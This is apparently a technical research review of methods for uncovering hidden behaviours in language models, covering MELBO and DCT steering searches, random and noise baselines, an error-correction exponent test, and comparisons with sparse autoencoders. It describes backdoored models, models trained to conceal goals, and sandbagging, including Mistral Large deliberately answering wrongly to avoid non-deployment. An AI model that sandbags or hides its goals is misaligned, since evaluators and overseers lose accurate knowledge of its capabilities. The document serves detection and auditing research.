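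Principal components involve no randomness and depend only on how activations vary at the source layer. If steering with the first 100 in both directions reveals the backdoor as often as the search does, the search did not need to look at later layers.

### How a better baseline changed the results on GPT-2

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that earlier baselines had been too weak in some experiments and too strong in others. They perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2 small as it enters layer 6, at every position of 16,000 text sequences (about 2 million tokens). Each perturbation adds αd to the original activation, where d is a unit direction and α runs from 0 to 101. By comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. They mainly measured the mean KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before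 and after the perturbation.

Some earlier researchers had used isotropic directions. Others had tried to correct for the shape of the activations by pushing from the original activation towards a randomly generated one with matching mean and covariance, or towards another real activation. These directions have the form

$$d\propto x^{\text{target}}-x^{\text{base}}$$

and so contain the negative of the original activation. Moving along d adds something new and also erases what was there. If the two activations are independent and equally variable around a common mean, each contributes half of the expected squared length, so half of the push is erasure.

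Lee and Heimersheim replaced this with what they call a mixture direction, the difference between two activations that are both unrelated to the original. They made one version from generated activations (the covariance-matched control above) and one from real activations. Both mixtures changed predictions less than the direction that subtracts the original, but more than isotropic vectors did.

The two mixtures had nearly the same effect. In the older experiments, a push towards a real activation had a larger effect than a push towards a generated one, which suggested that real activations contain special directions. Lee and Heimersheim think this difference probably came from subtracting the original activation. But both older directions subtract it, so subtraction alone doesn't explain the difference. The destination may also matter, since a long enough push towards a real activation ends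 at a state that the later layers normally handle, unlike a push towards a generated one.

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and earlier work found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions much more than a random error of the same size does. Researchers called this pathological. The reconstruction error looked much less unusual when compared with the mixture baselines. At layer 6, it had nearly the same effect as a covariance-matched perturbation, though the gap varied considerably between layers.

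Lee and Heimersheim then pushed along individual SAE feature directions, choosing features that were inactive in the text. Directions from every SAE they tried beat the isotropic baseline. Against the covariance-matched baseline, the result depended on the type of SAE and its sparsity (how many features it uses per token). SAEs that use fewer features had directions with larger effects, and some of the others fell below the baseline. With only the isotropic baseline, all of these SAEs would have appeared to find unusually influential directions.

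Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's predictions instead of only rebuilding the activation. At roughly 30 active features per token, the purely end-to-end features had the smallest effect of the three types compared, although they should have had the largest if directions that matter to the model's computation have the most impact. A variant that also preserves later activations came closer to ordinary SAEs but still had less effect at short lengths. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over the space, which would make them more like isotropic vectors. They add that comparing at equal sparsity may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active features.

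Training for importance did not increase impact, which weakens the case for treating impact as a measure of functional importance. However, nobody knows GPT-2's true features, so the experiment could rank directions by impact but could not check which were correct. Lee and Heimersheim also found the pattern less clear in individual curves than in the averages.

A control can match the statistics of real activations and still be unrealistic in other ways. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds artificial activations out of SAE features. These performed well in a sensitivity test but lacked the plateaus found around real activations, which are regions where small pushes barely change the output. A control that seems well matched for long pushes may therefore be a poor match for short ones, so the experimenter should compare whole curves over a range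 of R.

### Could random vectors do what MELBO does?

Mack and Turner had the impression that no value of R makes random vectors produce meaningfully different text. Their published notebooks include random vectors at the same R as the learned ones, so readers can check for themselves.

A commenter asked for a fuller test. He expected that random vectors would need to be longer, but saw no reason in advance why they would not give similar results at some length. If they did, a simpler explanation would be that any strong enough disturbance brings out a model's other behaviours. A reply cited Mack and Turner's impression and the equal-length comparison. Neither resolves his question, since he had already predicted that random vectors would look weaker at equal length.

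Another researcher later varied R for both kinds of vector on the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding them at layer 7 of 28. In one test, the prompt contained multiple-choice multiplication problems with a small square next to each correct option, followed by a new problem where the square marked a wrong option. The model chose the marked option but usually gave some other reason for its choice. The researcher sampled 64 answers per vector and counted those that mentioned the square. Random vectors increased the share that did, and MELBO vectors did so more efficiently. Both kinds also made the model more likely to tell a supposed four-year-old that Santa is fictional, and to get sums right after an instruction to answer like a toddler who can't count.

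So random vectors are useful at some scale, at least on these prompts, and the strong form of Mack and Turner's claim is wrong. The weaker claim, that optimised vectors achieve more for a given length or number of tries, still holds. But the researcher found that effective MELBO vectors sometimes produced much more erratic output than random vectors eight times as long. One MELBO answer to the Santa question began with fragments of broken template code but still counted as a success because it contained the target word.

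Nobody had planted these behaviours, and the unsteered model already showed some of them occasionally. For the Qwen backdoors, Mack and Turner report hit rates only for learned vectors. Random vectors seem unlikely to produce the cheese response, but fine-tuning had made it unusually easy to elicit, so their hit rate is worth measuring.

Random vectors did much worse on a password-locked mathematics model. The same researcher tested them on 32 competition problems and found no gain when the model always chose its most likely next token, and only a small gain from the best of 100 vectors when it sampled at random. On a similarly locked model, the best of 512 DCT directions raised accuracy from 3% to 23%. This is decent evidence that the DCT did more than disturb the model, but the two experiments used different questions and numbers of candidates, so the random vectors aren't a matched baseline.

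### Noise as a rival method

Adding random noise is also a way to look for hidden behaviour that takes little compute, and a search that uses more compute should have to outperform it. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to a model's weights. For each of five random seeds, they raised the noise level in 100 small steps and measured accuracy at each step. They divided the highest accuracy by the accuracy without noise. Taking the best of about 500 noisy models would make almost any model look improved, so they ran the same procedure on models that were not underperforming.

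That control gave ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Models told to answer badly had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3. Two password-locked models reached ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 without the password, and at most 1.01 with it. More seeds helped further, and the best accuracy was still rising at 100 seeds.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the model with the largest ratio, 10.3, must have started below 10%, whereas random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. Noise that destroyed both the instruction to answer wrongly and everything the model knew would therefore have more than doubled its score. The locked model with a ratio of 5.0 is better evidence because it had to work out arithmetic answers instead of choosing from a list.

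In another test, Mistral Large read a note implying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. The unaltered model solved 20 of 30 problems (67%), while two noisy versions solved all 30. If the true accuracy was 67%, the chance of at least one perfect score in 500 tries would be about 0.3%. But 20 correct answers out of 30 are also compatible with a true accuracy of 80%, which would raise that chance to nearly one half. The written reasoning makes luck less plausible, because the unaltered model often explained that it was answering incorrectly to stay deployable, while the two perfect versions never mentioned the incentive.

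Noise was much less useful in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, whose red team trained models to imitate a weaker one. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant, but too small and inconsistent to identify the underperforming models. Models the same researchers had only told to underperform typically doubled their scores with noise. The ratio itself may explain part of this contrast, since a model that drops from 73% to 60% reaches only 1.22 even if it recovers all the lost accuracy. The share of lost accuracy recovered would be easier to compare across models.

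Weight noise alters every layer at once, and its effect depends on the input, so it is a competing method rather than a control for MELBO. Adding one random vector at every token position is a closer match. Researchers tried this on a model trained to conceal a hidden goal. At the best strength they tested, the model revealed the goal in about 0.7% of answers to probing questions, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise. At that rate, someone reading 100 answers would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one admission, compared with 10% to 18% without noise. The researchers considered the improvement small. They also noted that the model had specifically learned not to talk about its goal, and that this habit may withstand noise better than a secret the model keeps by reasoning about it.

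Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted three kinds of secret: a word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. They added Gaussian noise to the residual stream, tuned its size on separate data, and gave the resulting answers to a second model, which tried to guess the secret. Noise was largely ineffective when the questions asked for the secret directly. The small gains came mainly from less coherent text that leaked clues, such as emojis associated with one gender. Writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue revealed the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time.

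They also included high-temperature sampling, which makes a model's choice of words more random without touching its activations, and it helped about as little as noise. This is a useful extra control for MELBO, because a method that only makes the output more varied should do no better than a higher temperature. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that Gaussian noise alone, added to the activations of several open-weight models, raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%. A searched vector that overrides refusal therefore needs a random control at least as much as one that reveals a backdoor.

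## A sensitivity test calibrated on a network with known features

A random baseline can show that a direction has an unusually large effect, but not that the network treats it differently from its mixtures with other directions. In the additive toy map, a mixture of two features sometimes changes the later layers' activations more than either feature does alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a test that compares directions with their own mixtures. They ran it on language models and on a small network with known features. The results from the small network show what to expect from a true feature.

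### Plateaus and error correction

The test relies on activation plateaus, which are regions around a model's real activations where small perturbations barely change the later layers. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports that when activations from real text were rotated in random directions, GPT-2 small's predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The predictions began to change immediately when the rotation started from randomly generated activations with a realistic mean and covariance. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports similar regions in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement.

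Superposition may explain this. Feature directions in superposition overlap, so each active feature also registers slightly along inactive ones, an effect called interference. Heimersheim and Mendel give rough figures of 100 active features out of 20,000. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. If every active feature has strength 1, interference from 100 of them adds up to about 0.36 on a typical inactive feature.

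A network that computes with such features, rather than only storing them, would pass these errors from layer to layer. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues worked out how a network can compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take from this theory the prediction that the network must suppress small spurious readings while letting real features through. They call this feature-specific error correction.

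If networks do this, a random push should have little effect, because it spreads over thousands of features and moves each one too little to overcome the suppression. A push along a single feature should overcome it at a shorter length. As early evidence, Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushes towards other real activations left the plateau sooner than pushes towards generated ones, but Heimersheim lost confidence in this evidence after his later work with Lee on baselines. He had also warned that the plateaus might only reflect GPT-2 behaving strangely on unnatural activations.

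### Measuring the exponent

1. Take the activation a at the last token of a short text, at an early layer (layer 2 by default). Rotate it by an angle α towards a direction d while keeping its length fixed:

$$a(\alpha)=\cos\alpha\;a+\sin\alpha\;\lVert a\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

   Here d_⊥ is the part of d that is orthogonal to a.

2. Run the rest of the model and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved. Take the median over 30 texts.
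3. Increase α until this distance passes a threshold T. The angle at which it does so is the plateau-breaking angle.
4. Repeat this for a second direction, and then for mixtures of the two. A mixture points along cos φ d₁ + sin φ d₂, where φ runs from 0 to 90 degrees. The experimenter first makes d₁ and d₂ orthogonal to a and to each other.

The rotation removes some of the original activation, but unlike the older GPT-2 baselines, it removes the same amount for every direction at a given angle.

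*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* had already used a threshold crossing, recording the step at which the distance at layer 11 reached 20. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also began with a single threshold for all directions, but they found that sensitivity varied too much, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure. Some directions never reached the threshold, and others crossed it almost at once. They therefore set the threshold T separately for each pair, at half the maximum response of the less responsive direction, so that both directions always cross it.

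The last step is to fit an exponent p to the plateau-breaking angles:

$$\sin\alpha(\varphi)=\left[\left(\frac{\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p\right]^{-1/p}$$

Here α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the two pure directions, and α(φ) is the angle for the mixture. The formula assumes that the response to a perturbation v depends only on Σᵢ wᵢ|⟨fᵢ, v⟩|^p, where the fᵢ are the directions the network responds to and the wᵢ are its sensitivities to them. It also assumes that d₁ and d₂ are two of the fᵢ and that the others contribute little. Plotting sin α(φ) as the distance from the origin at angle φ gives a superellipse, which is an ellipse at p = 2 and bulges towards a rectangle as p grows.

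### What the exponent means

Suppose two directions each break the plateau at 20 degrees. In an equal mixture, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2, and the formula becomes

$$\sin\alpha=2^{\frac12-\frac1p}\,\sin 20^\circ$$

At p = 2 the factor in front is 1, so the mixture also breaks the plateau at 20 degrees. At p = 3 the factor is 1.12, and the mixture breaks it at 22.6 degrees. As p grows without limit, the factor approaches √2 and the angle approaches 28.9 degrees. In that limit each direction has its own threshold, and a mixture breaks the plateau only when one of its two components is large enough to do so alone.

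When the two directions aren't equally sensitive, the difference between p = 2 and a larger p shows up in what happens when an experimenter tilts d₁ slightly towards d₂. For a small tilt ε, the response depends on

$$w_1\cos^p\varepsilon+w_2\sin^p\varepsilon\;\approx\;w_1-\tfrac p2\,w_1\varepsilon^2+w_2\,\varepsilon^p$$

At p = 2 this is w₁ + (w₂ − w₁)ε², so tilting towards a more sensitive direction always increases the response, and only the more sensitive direction of the pair can be a peak. For p above 2, ε^p is much smaller than ε² when ε is small, so a small tilt reduces the response even if d₂ is far more sensitive than d₁. Each pure direction is then a local peak, with a higher response than nearby mixtures.

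When p = 2, the response is quadratic, like the one a single Jacobian gives for very small pushes. It has only one peak (and its opposite) unless several directions tie, so it can't single out the thousands of features that superposition requires. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that error correction needs p above 2. Even then, a mixture of strong features can get a larger response than a weak feature. At p = 3, if two features have sensitivity 3 and a third has sensitivity 1, an equal mixture of the first two gets a response of 2.1, about twice that of the third. A search that ranked directions only by impact would therefore put this mixture above a real feature.

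### The denoising network

The toy network receives a list of d features, of which two are set to 1 and the rest to 0, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.03 added to every entry. Its task is to return the clean list. It computes

$$y=c_{\text{out}}\,E^\top\tanh^3(c_{\text{in}}\,E\,x)$$

where E connects the d inputs to 1,024 hidden neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built versions with 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features, or 4, 8 and 16 per neuron, so the hidden layer has to handle the features in superposition. They didn't train E. Its entries are random, mostly 0 and otherwise 1 or −1, and the fitting adjusts only the two scaling factors and the share of nonzero entries. Errors on the two active features count 500 to 2,000 times as much as errors on the others, because otherwise the network could do well by always returning zero.

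They kept the same two features active and ran the test on 80 sampled pairs of inactive features in each network. They added the push to the input instead of rotating the input. The median p for the true features was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest at 16 features per neuron. In one example from the network with 8,192 features, pushes along the two feature directions broke the plateau at lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3, a push along their equal mixture at 4.70, and pushes along random directions at 5.93. The mixture needed a push about 12% longer than the pure directions, which is what the formula gives for p = 3.

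The exponent fell steadily as the test directions were tilted away from the true features, reaching 2 for random directions. At a cosine of 0.8 with the true features, it was already between 2.3 and 2.6, so more than half of the excess over 2 had disappeared. A direction with that cosine would count as recovered under some scoring thresholds in use. The exponent is therefore a strict test of alignment, but it will miss directions that are only roughly right.

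Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values, because the network has only two layers, binary features and an unusual activation function. The function, tanh³, turns an input of 0.1 into about 0.001, so some of the flat response to small pushes is built in. A transformer would have to produce a flat response some other way. The pushes also go into the input, where each feature has its own axis. In a language model, the experimenter perturbs the residual stream, where features are presumably already in superposition, so a push along one feature would also register on others.

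The sizes of the pushes raise a further doubt. An active feature has a value of 1, but a push along an inactive feature had to exceed 4 to break the plateau. Random pushes broke it at a length of 5.93, yet the noise that the network was tuned to remove has a typical length of about 16 when there are 8,192 features. So the plateau doesn't correspond closely to the range of noise that the network is supposed to correct. The experiment shows that the test can pick out true features in a network that computes in superposition, but it is less convincing as a scale for converting a language model's p into a degree of alignment.

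Researchers have since trained a network of 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 functions at once, apparently in superposition. Repeating the calibration on this network would show whether the result holds with learned weights and a standard activation function.

### Results in language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the full comparison on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. They built 33 contrastive directions from matched prompts: 14 for concepts such as gender, wealth and verb tense, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. They kept only the 318 pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1, because making two overlapping directions orthogonal would distort them.

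The SAE directions were the 33 most active in a sample of web text, and 33 MELBO directions would give the reported 528 pairs. The controls were isotropic random directions, principal components, and random differences. Each random difference averages 30 differences between unrelated real activations, to match how the contrastive directions were built.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push needed by an equal mixture |
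|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The last column applies the equal-mixture formula to the mean p. These effects are small, and the typical mismatch between the measured points and the fitted curve was at most 2%, not much less than the 3.3% for MELBO, although averaging over many pairs helps.

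Each direction appears in many pairs, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim calculated the intervals by resampling directions instead of pairs. The interval for MELBO starts at 2.01 and overlaps those of all three controls. If we treat the intervals as roughly normal, the MELBO mean is about 1.5 standard errors above the random-difference mean, compared with 2.6 for SAE directions and more than 4 for contrastive ones. The evidence that the network privileges contrastive directions is fairly strong, but the evidence that it privileges the directions a high-impact search returns is only suggestive.

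The MELBO result is also harder to interpret because MELBO searches for peaks of sensitivity, and a p above 2 means that the pure directions are peaks. Some of the agreement therefore comes from how MELBO selects its vectors. Selection alone can't produce a p above 2, since even MELBO's vectors would give a p of 2 if the response were purely quadratic. But if the response has several peaks, MELBO will tend to find them whether or not they represent anything. The contrastive directions weren't selected for sensitivity, so their high p is more informative.

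The control with random differences doesn't show what p would be for a blend of only a few features, which is the kind of wrong direction a search is more likely to return. A single difference between two activations might consist of a moderate number of features, but an average of 30 unrelated differences blends far more of them and should look much like a covariance-matched random vector. It is still a fair control for the averaging in a contrastive direction.

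The contrastive result held up well when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the source and target layers, the token position, the type of text, the threshold and the measure of downstream change, and when they added the push instead of rotating. They also repeated the test on five more models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. They repeated only the contrastive part on these models, so the SAE and MELBO results come only from Gemma.

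They also tilted 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, and p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0, much as it had in the toy network. They suggest that the true features of a language model have a higher p than the measured values, because a contrastive direction probably only approximates a feature. This is possible, since features in the toy network with a p of 3 to 3.4 give a p of about 2.4 when the test directions are somewhat misaligned. But a perfectly aligned direction in a network with weaker error correction could also give 2.4, so a single measurement can't distinguish the two cases.

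The exponent doesn't measure impact either, since the formula divides out each direction's own sensitivity. In earlier experiments on three models, contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than random ones, while SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. Yet the SAE directions in Gemma have a mean p of 2.28. The two experiments chose their SAE directions differently, which may explain some of this, but a direction can also be both privileged over its mixtures and fairly weak. A MELBO search could easily miss such a direction.

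### From a high exponent to a feature

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two other explanations of their results. Plateaus might come from a general robustness that the model learned in training, not from correcting interference. Their account of the cause would then be wrong, but contrastive directions would still differ from controls. Alternatively, real activations might lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, and the network might push activations that are slightly off the surface back onto it. Error correction would then not depend on fixed feature directions.

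The second explanation could account for the high p of contrastive directions. Such a direction leads from one kind of real activation to another, so it may stay close to the surface, while a mixture of two such directions may leave it. The wealth and gender pair is some evidence against this. Plenty of ordinary text is about poor women, and steering Gemma along the mixture produced a story about a homeless woman, yet the pair had a p of 2.40. A mixture of French and Haskell is presumably much less natural. If unnatural combinations had a clearly higher p than natural ones, that would favour the curved-surface explanation.

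Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim now think that p above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions that maximise p and found some with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features. They haven't published the details, but a simple example shows how this could happen. In the earlier case of two orthogonal features that have an effect only together, the change is proportional to xy. Pushing along x + y or x − y has an effect, but an equal mixture of those two directions is x or y alone and has none. The sum and the difference therefore look extremely privileged, although neither is one of the two features. The measured curve would not be a superellipse, so a poor fit would probably expose this particular case.

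A high p may not be necessary either. In the additive toy map, two orthogonal features with squared gates and separate outputs have a p of 4. If both features write to the same output, the size of the change is x² + y², which depends only on the overall length of the push, so p is exactly 2. The test would then reject both true features. This may well matter for language models if many of their input directions share a small number of outputs.

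A later use of the exponent test did not show J-lens directions to be privileged, which is difficult to reconcile with other evidence. The J-lens, or Jacobian lens, is Anthropic's method for finding which words an activation is disposed to produce. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, it uses an averaged Jacobian from each layer to a target layer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* found the evidence for the method convincing and reports that its core claims also held on Qwen3.6-27B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the exponent test on that model, at layer 36 of 64, with 100 pairs of J-lens directions for Chinese words. Contrastive directions in the same model again had a p above 2.

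Ferreira da Silva responded by trusting both the J-lens and his own test less. That seems right, since this model has no known answer to check either against. The two could also measure different things. A direction can be good for reading a word out of an activation even if error correction doesn't protect it, and there is no particular reason to expect a method based on an averaged Jacobian to find peaks that appear only under larger pushes.

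Planting a backdoor could provide a more informative check. The experimenter would compute a contrastive direction between triggered and clean prompts, pair it with unrelated directions, and measure p in both the backdoored model and the original. If p tracks the directions a network uses, it should be close to 2 in the original model and higher in the backdoored one, unless the trigger took over a direction the model already used. If p were 2 in both models but removing the direction disabled the backdoor, that would suggest the test had missed a direction the model uses.

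## Comparison with sparse autoencoders, Jacobian vectors and contrastive vectors

An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour could also steer with SAE features, the singular vectors of a Jacobian or contrastive vectors, and one of these might reveal the behaviour with less work than a high-impact search. No published experiment appears to compare MELBO or a DCT with an SAE on the same planted target. The existing comparisons are narrower, and most change something besides the method.

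### A fair comparison on one planted model

The methods need very different amounts of data and compute. These figures come from published runs on models of different sizes.

| Method | Data | Directions returned | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELBO | One prompt | 32 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 gradient steps per vector |
| Exponential DCT | About 8 prompts | 512 | About 5,000 backward passes |
| Jacobian vectors | One prompt | 12, each with two signs | About 15 forward passes |
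| SAE | 500 million tokens | 73,728 | About 12 hours on one GPU |
| Contrastive vector | About 150 labelled prompts | 1 | One or two forward passes per prompt |

The SAE figures are from Korznikov and colleagues, who trained theirs on Gemma-2-2B. Every later audit of the same model can reuse a trained SAE, so the compute for training it belongs in a separate column from the compute for using it.

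The experimenter can give every method the same clean prompts for choosing candidates and the same number of tries, but not the same training data. With 100 tries per method, the experimenter can test 100 vectors each from MELBO and the exponential DCT, but only 50 from the Jacobian method, because the sign of each Jacobian vector is arbitrary and both directions need a try.

The comparison needs 100 candidates from the SAE's 73,728 features. Choosing the features that are most active on clean prompts would discard any feature that responds only to the trigger. A better rule is to add each feature direction, scaled to length R, to the activations on a clean prompt and keep the 100 that change the target layer most. This takes one forward pass per feature. It also applies MELBO's criterion to the SAE's directions, so any remaining difference in hits would come mainly from which directions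 each method considers. The planted response should play no part in choosing candidates for any method.

All the vectors should be added at the same layer and token positions. If a public SAE exists for only one layer, the other methods should use that layer too. All the methods should also use the same small set of values for R, because a scaling rule that suits one method can make another ineffective. For example, *LLM Forensics* (2026) tests SAE features on prompts without a trigger and scales each feature by its estimated maximum activation on clean prompts. If only the trigger activates a feature, that maximum is close to zero, so the added vector is too.

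Ablating SAE features needs an extra control, because the SAE's imperfect reconstruction could disable the backdoor by itself. *LLM Forensics* counts an ablation only if the backdoor still works at least half the time when the full reconstruction replaces the original activation.

Building a contrastive vector from triggered and clean prompts requires knowing the trigger, so this vector belongs in the comparison as a reference. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still build a contrastive vector, but has to guess what to contrast, such as honest and dishonest answers.

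### Features that ordinary text never activates

The main argument for searching by impact is that an SAE has no reason to learn some of the features an auditor cares about. An SAE's training minimises something like

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,[\text{number of active entries}]$$

where x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and λ sets the price of using an entry. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of tokens, with strength a. Leaving it out of the dictionary adds about pa² to the average error. If p is zero, it adds nothing, and an entry spent on that feature is one fewer for the features that do fire. MELBO and DCTs never use p. If a push along the feature changes later layers strongly, they can find it however rare it is.

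Some evidence suggests that the training text matters in this way. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites work in which SAEs trained on a chat model's activations on the base model's pretraining text did not find the chat model's refusal direction. Even if an SAE learns a rare feature, an auditor may never see it. Korznikov and colleagues treat an entry as dead if it is active on fewer than one token in a million, and they leave dead entries out of their interpretability scores.

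A model may still track a rare feature on ordinary text. A backdoored model has to check every prompt for the trigger, and the check may affect its activations even when the trigger is absent. If the trigger is two zeros, a prompt with one zero might activate part of the same mechanism. Many backdoors also use concepts that are common in ordinary text. Qin and colleagues' backdoor responded to fruit, and the supervised vectors that activated it resembled SAE features for fruit.

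But a weak trace may not be enough for an SAE to learn the direction. Suppose the model writes a varying signal of typical size 0.1 along the trigger direction on every token. Leaving it out adds 0.01 to the error, the same as leaving out a feature of strength 1 that fires on 1% of tokens. To capture the signal, however, the SAE would have to keep an entry active on every token, which incurs 100 times the sparsity penalty. If the signal were constant, the SAE's bias would capture it without needing an entry. So the reply is most convincing when ordinary text occasionally activates the trigger feature strongly.

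An experiment with planted behaviors could settle this. Researchers could train one copy of a model to give an odd response whenever a prompt mentions a common concept, and another to give the same response to a random string that appears nowhere else. They would train SAEs on the activations of both models, using text without either trigger. They would then train another SAE on the random-string model with triggered text mixed in at, say, one example per 100,000 tokens. Finally, they would run MELBO and an exponential DCT on clean prompts, giving every method the same number of tries.

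If the SAE trained without the random string still finds a direction that sets off the backdoor, the reply is right for that trigger. If only the SAE trained with triggered text finds it, and the impact searches find it from clean prompts, the searches have the claimed advantage. If the searches fail, as MELBO did on the fruit backdoor, the criticism of SAEs would be correct but wouldn't help an auditor. The experimenter can also test for tracking directly by computing a contrastive trigger direction and measuring how much clean activations vary along it before and after planting. An increase would mean the planted model responds along that direction even without the trigger.

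### How well SAEs recover known features

Recent synthetic tests show that SAEs can miss features even when those features fire, but how many they miss depends on the type of SAE. In the 3,200-feature test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four types did poorly, but TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally frequent. TopK fixes the number of active entries for each sample, whereas the closely related BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK's recovery fell to 43%, although all four types explained about 71% of the variance.

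Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made their 16,384 synthetic features correlated and hierarchical, so that some features could fire only when a broader one did. They scored each SAE entry as a detector for its closest true feature using F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one score with a maximum of 1. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while supervised probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to separate cleanly. As the features became more crowded, one type of SAE explained more variance but recovered the features less accurately.

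Feature sparsity seems to explain part of the disagreement between studies. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds, in theory and on synthetic data, that standard SAEs fully recover the true features only when they are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* reports that a different training algorithm recovers nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, but each of its samples contains only three features, or 0.07% of the total, compared with about 0.6% in the 3,200-feature test. TopK's near-perfect score in that denser test shows that the training method also matters. A fair comparison should therefore include more than one kind of SAE, so that MELBO doesn't win merely because it was compared with a weak SAE.

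On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had to keep some of their random starting values. In the most successful version, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's answers.

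Training could still move these directions a long way, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature. When the directions were completely frozen, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62 and the explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58, but at one sparsity level they matched the trained SAE on concept detection, at 0.70. The result is better evidence about the usual tests than about SAEs, which is also how Korznikov and colleagues present it. It suggests adding a frozen SAE as a control in steering tests, since any dictionary with tens of thousands of directions has many chances to contain a useful one.

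*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses two kinds of control, a perfect dictionary made of the first 4,096 true features and degraded SAEs with random or shuffled weights. A steering test on a toy network should include both kinds, because a test that can't distinguish the true directions from shuffled ones can't rank MELBO against an SAE.

The closest thing to a direct test used a language model with known internal units. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. In each layer's MLP (the part that processes each token separately), at most eight of 8,192 neurons can be active on a token. Neuron i's activation depends on the input's component along a known vector kᵢ, and the neuron adds a multiple of a known vector vᵢ to the output. The MLP's output is therefore a weighted sum of at most eight known vectors.

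They trained two dictionaries on the middle layer, each with 8,192 entries and eight active at a time. The SAE reconstructed the layer's output from the output itself. The transcoder predicted the output from the layer's input, so it had to learn what the layer computes. The average best cosine with the true output vectors was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. The best of 8,192 random vectors in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24. The transcoder still scored higher than the SAE when they changed the number of active entries or the sparsity rule, so its advantage didn't depend on exactly matching the layer's design.

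This is encouraging for DCTs, which also learn from how the network responds, not just from its activations. But a transcoder learns to model one layer from millions of ordinary inputs, while a DCT learns to model about ten layers from perturbing activations on a few prompts. The transcoder's recovery was also far from complete.

All the trained models are public, so someone could run a DCT on the same layer and compare its input directions with the kᵢ and its output directions with the vᵢ. A single Jacobian would show very little, because on any one token it is the sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ over the active neurons. That sum has rank at most eight, and the other 8,184 neurons contribute nothing to it. A larger perturbation could activate some of them, although each may displace another.

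### Audits that compare several tools

The largest comparison on planted behaviours is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. A run succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

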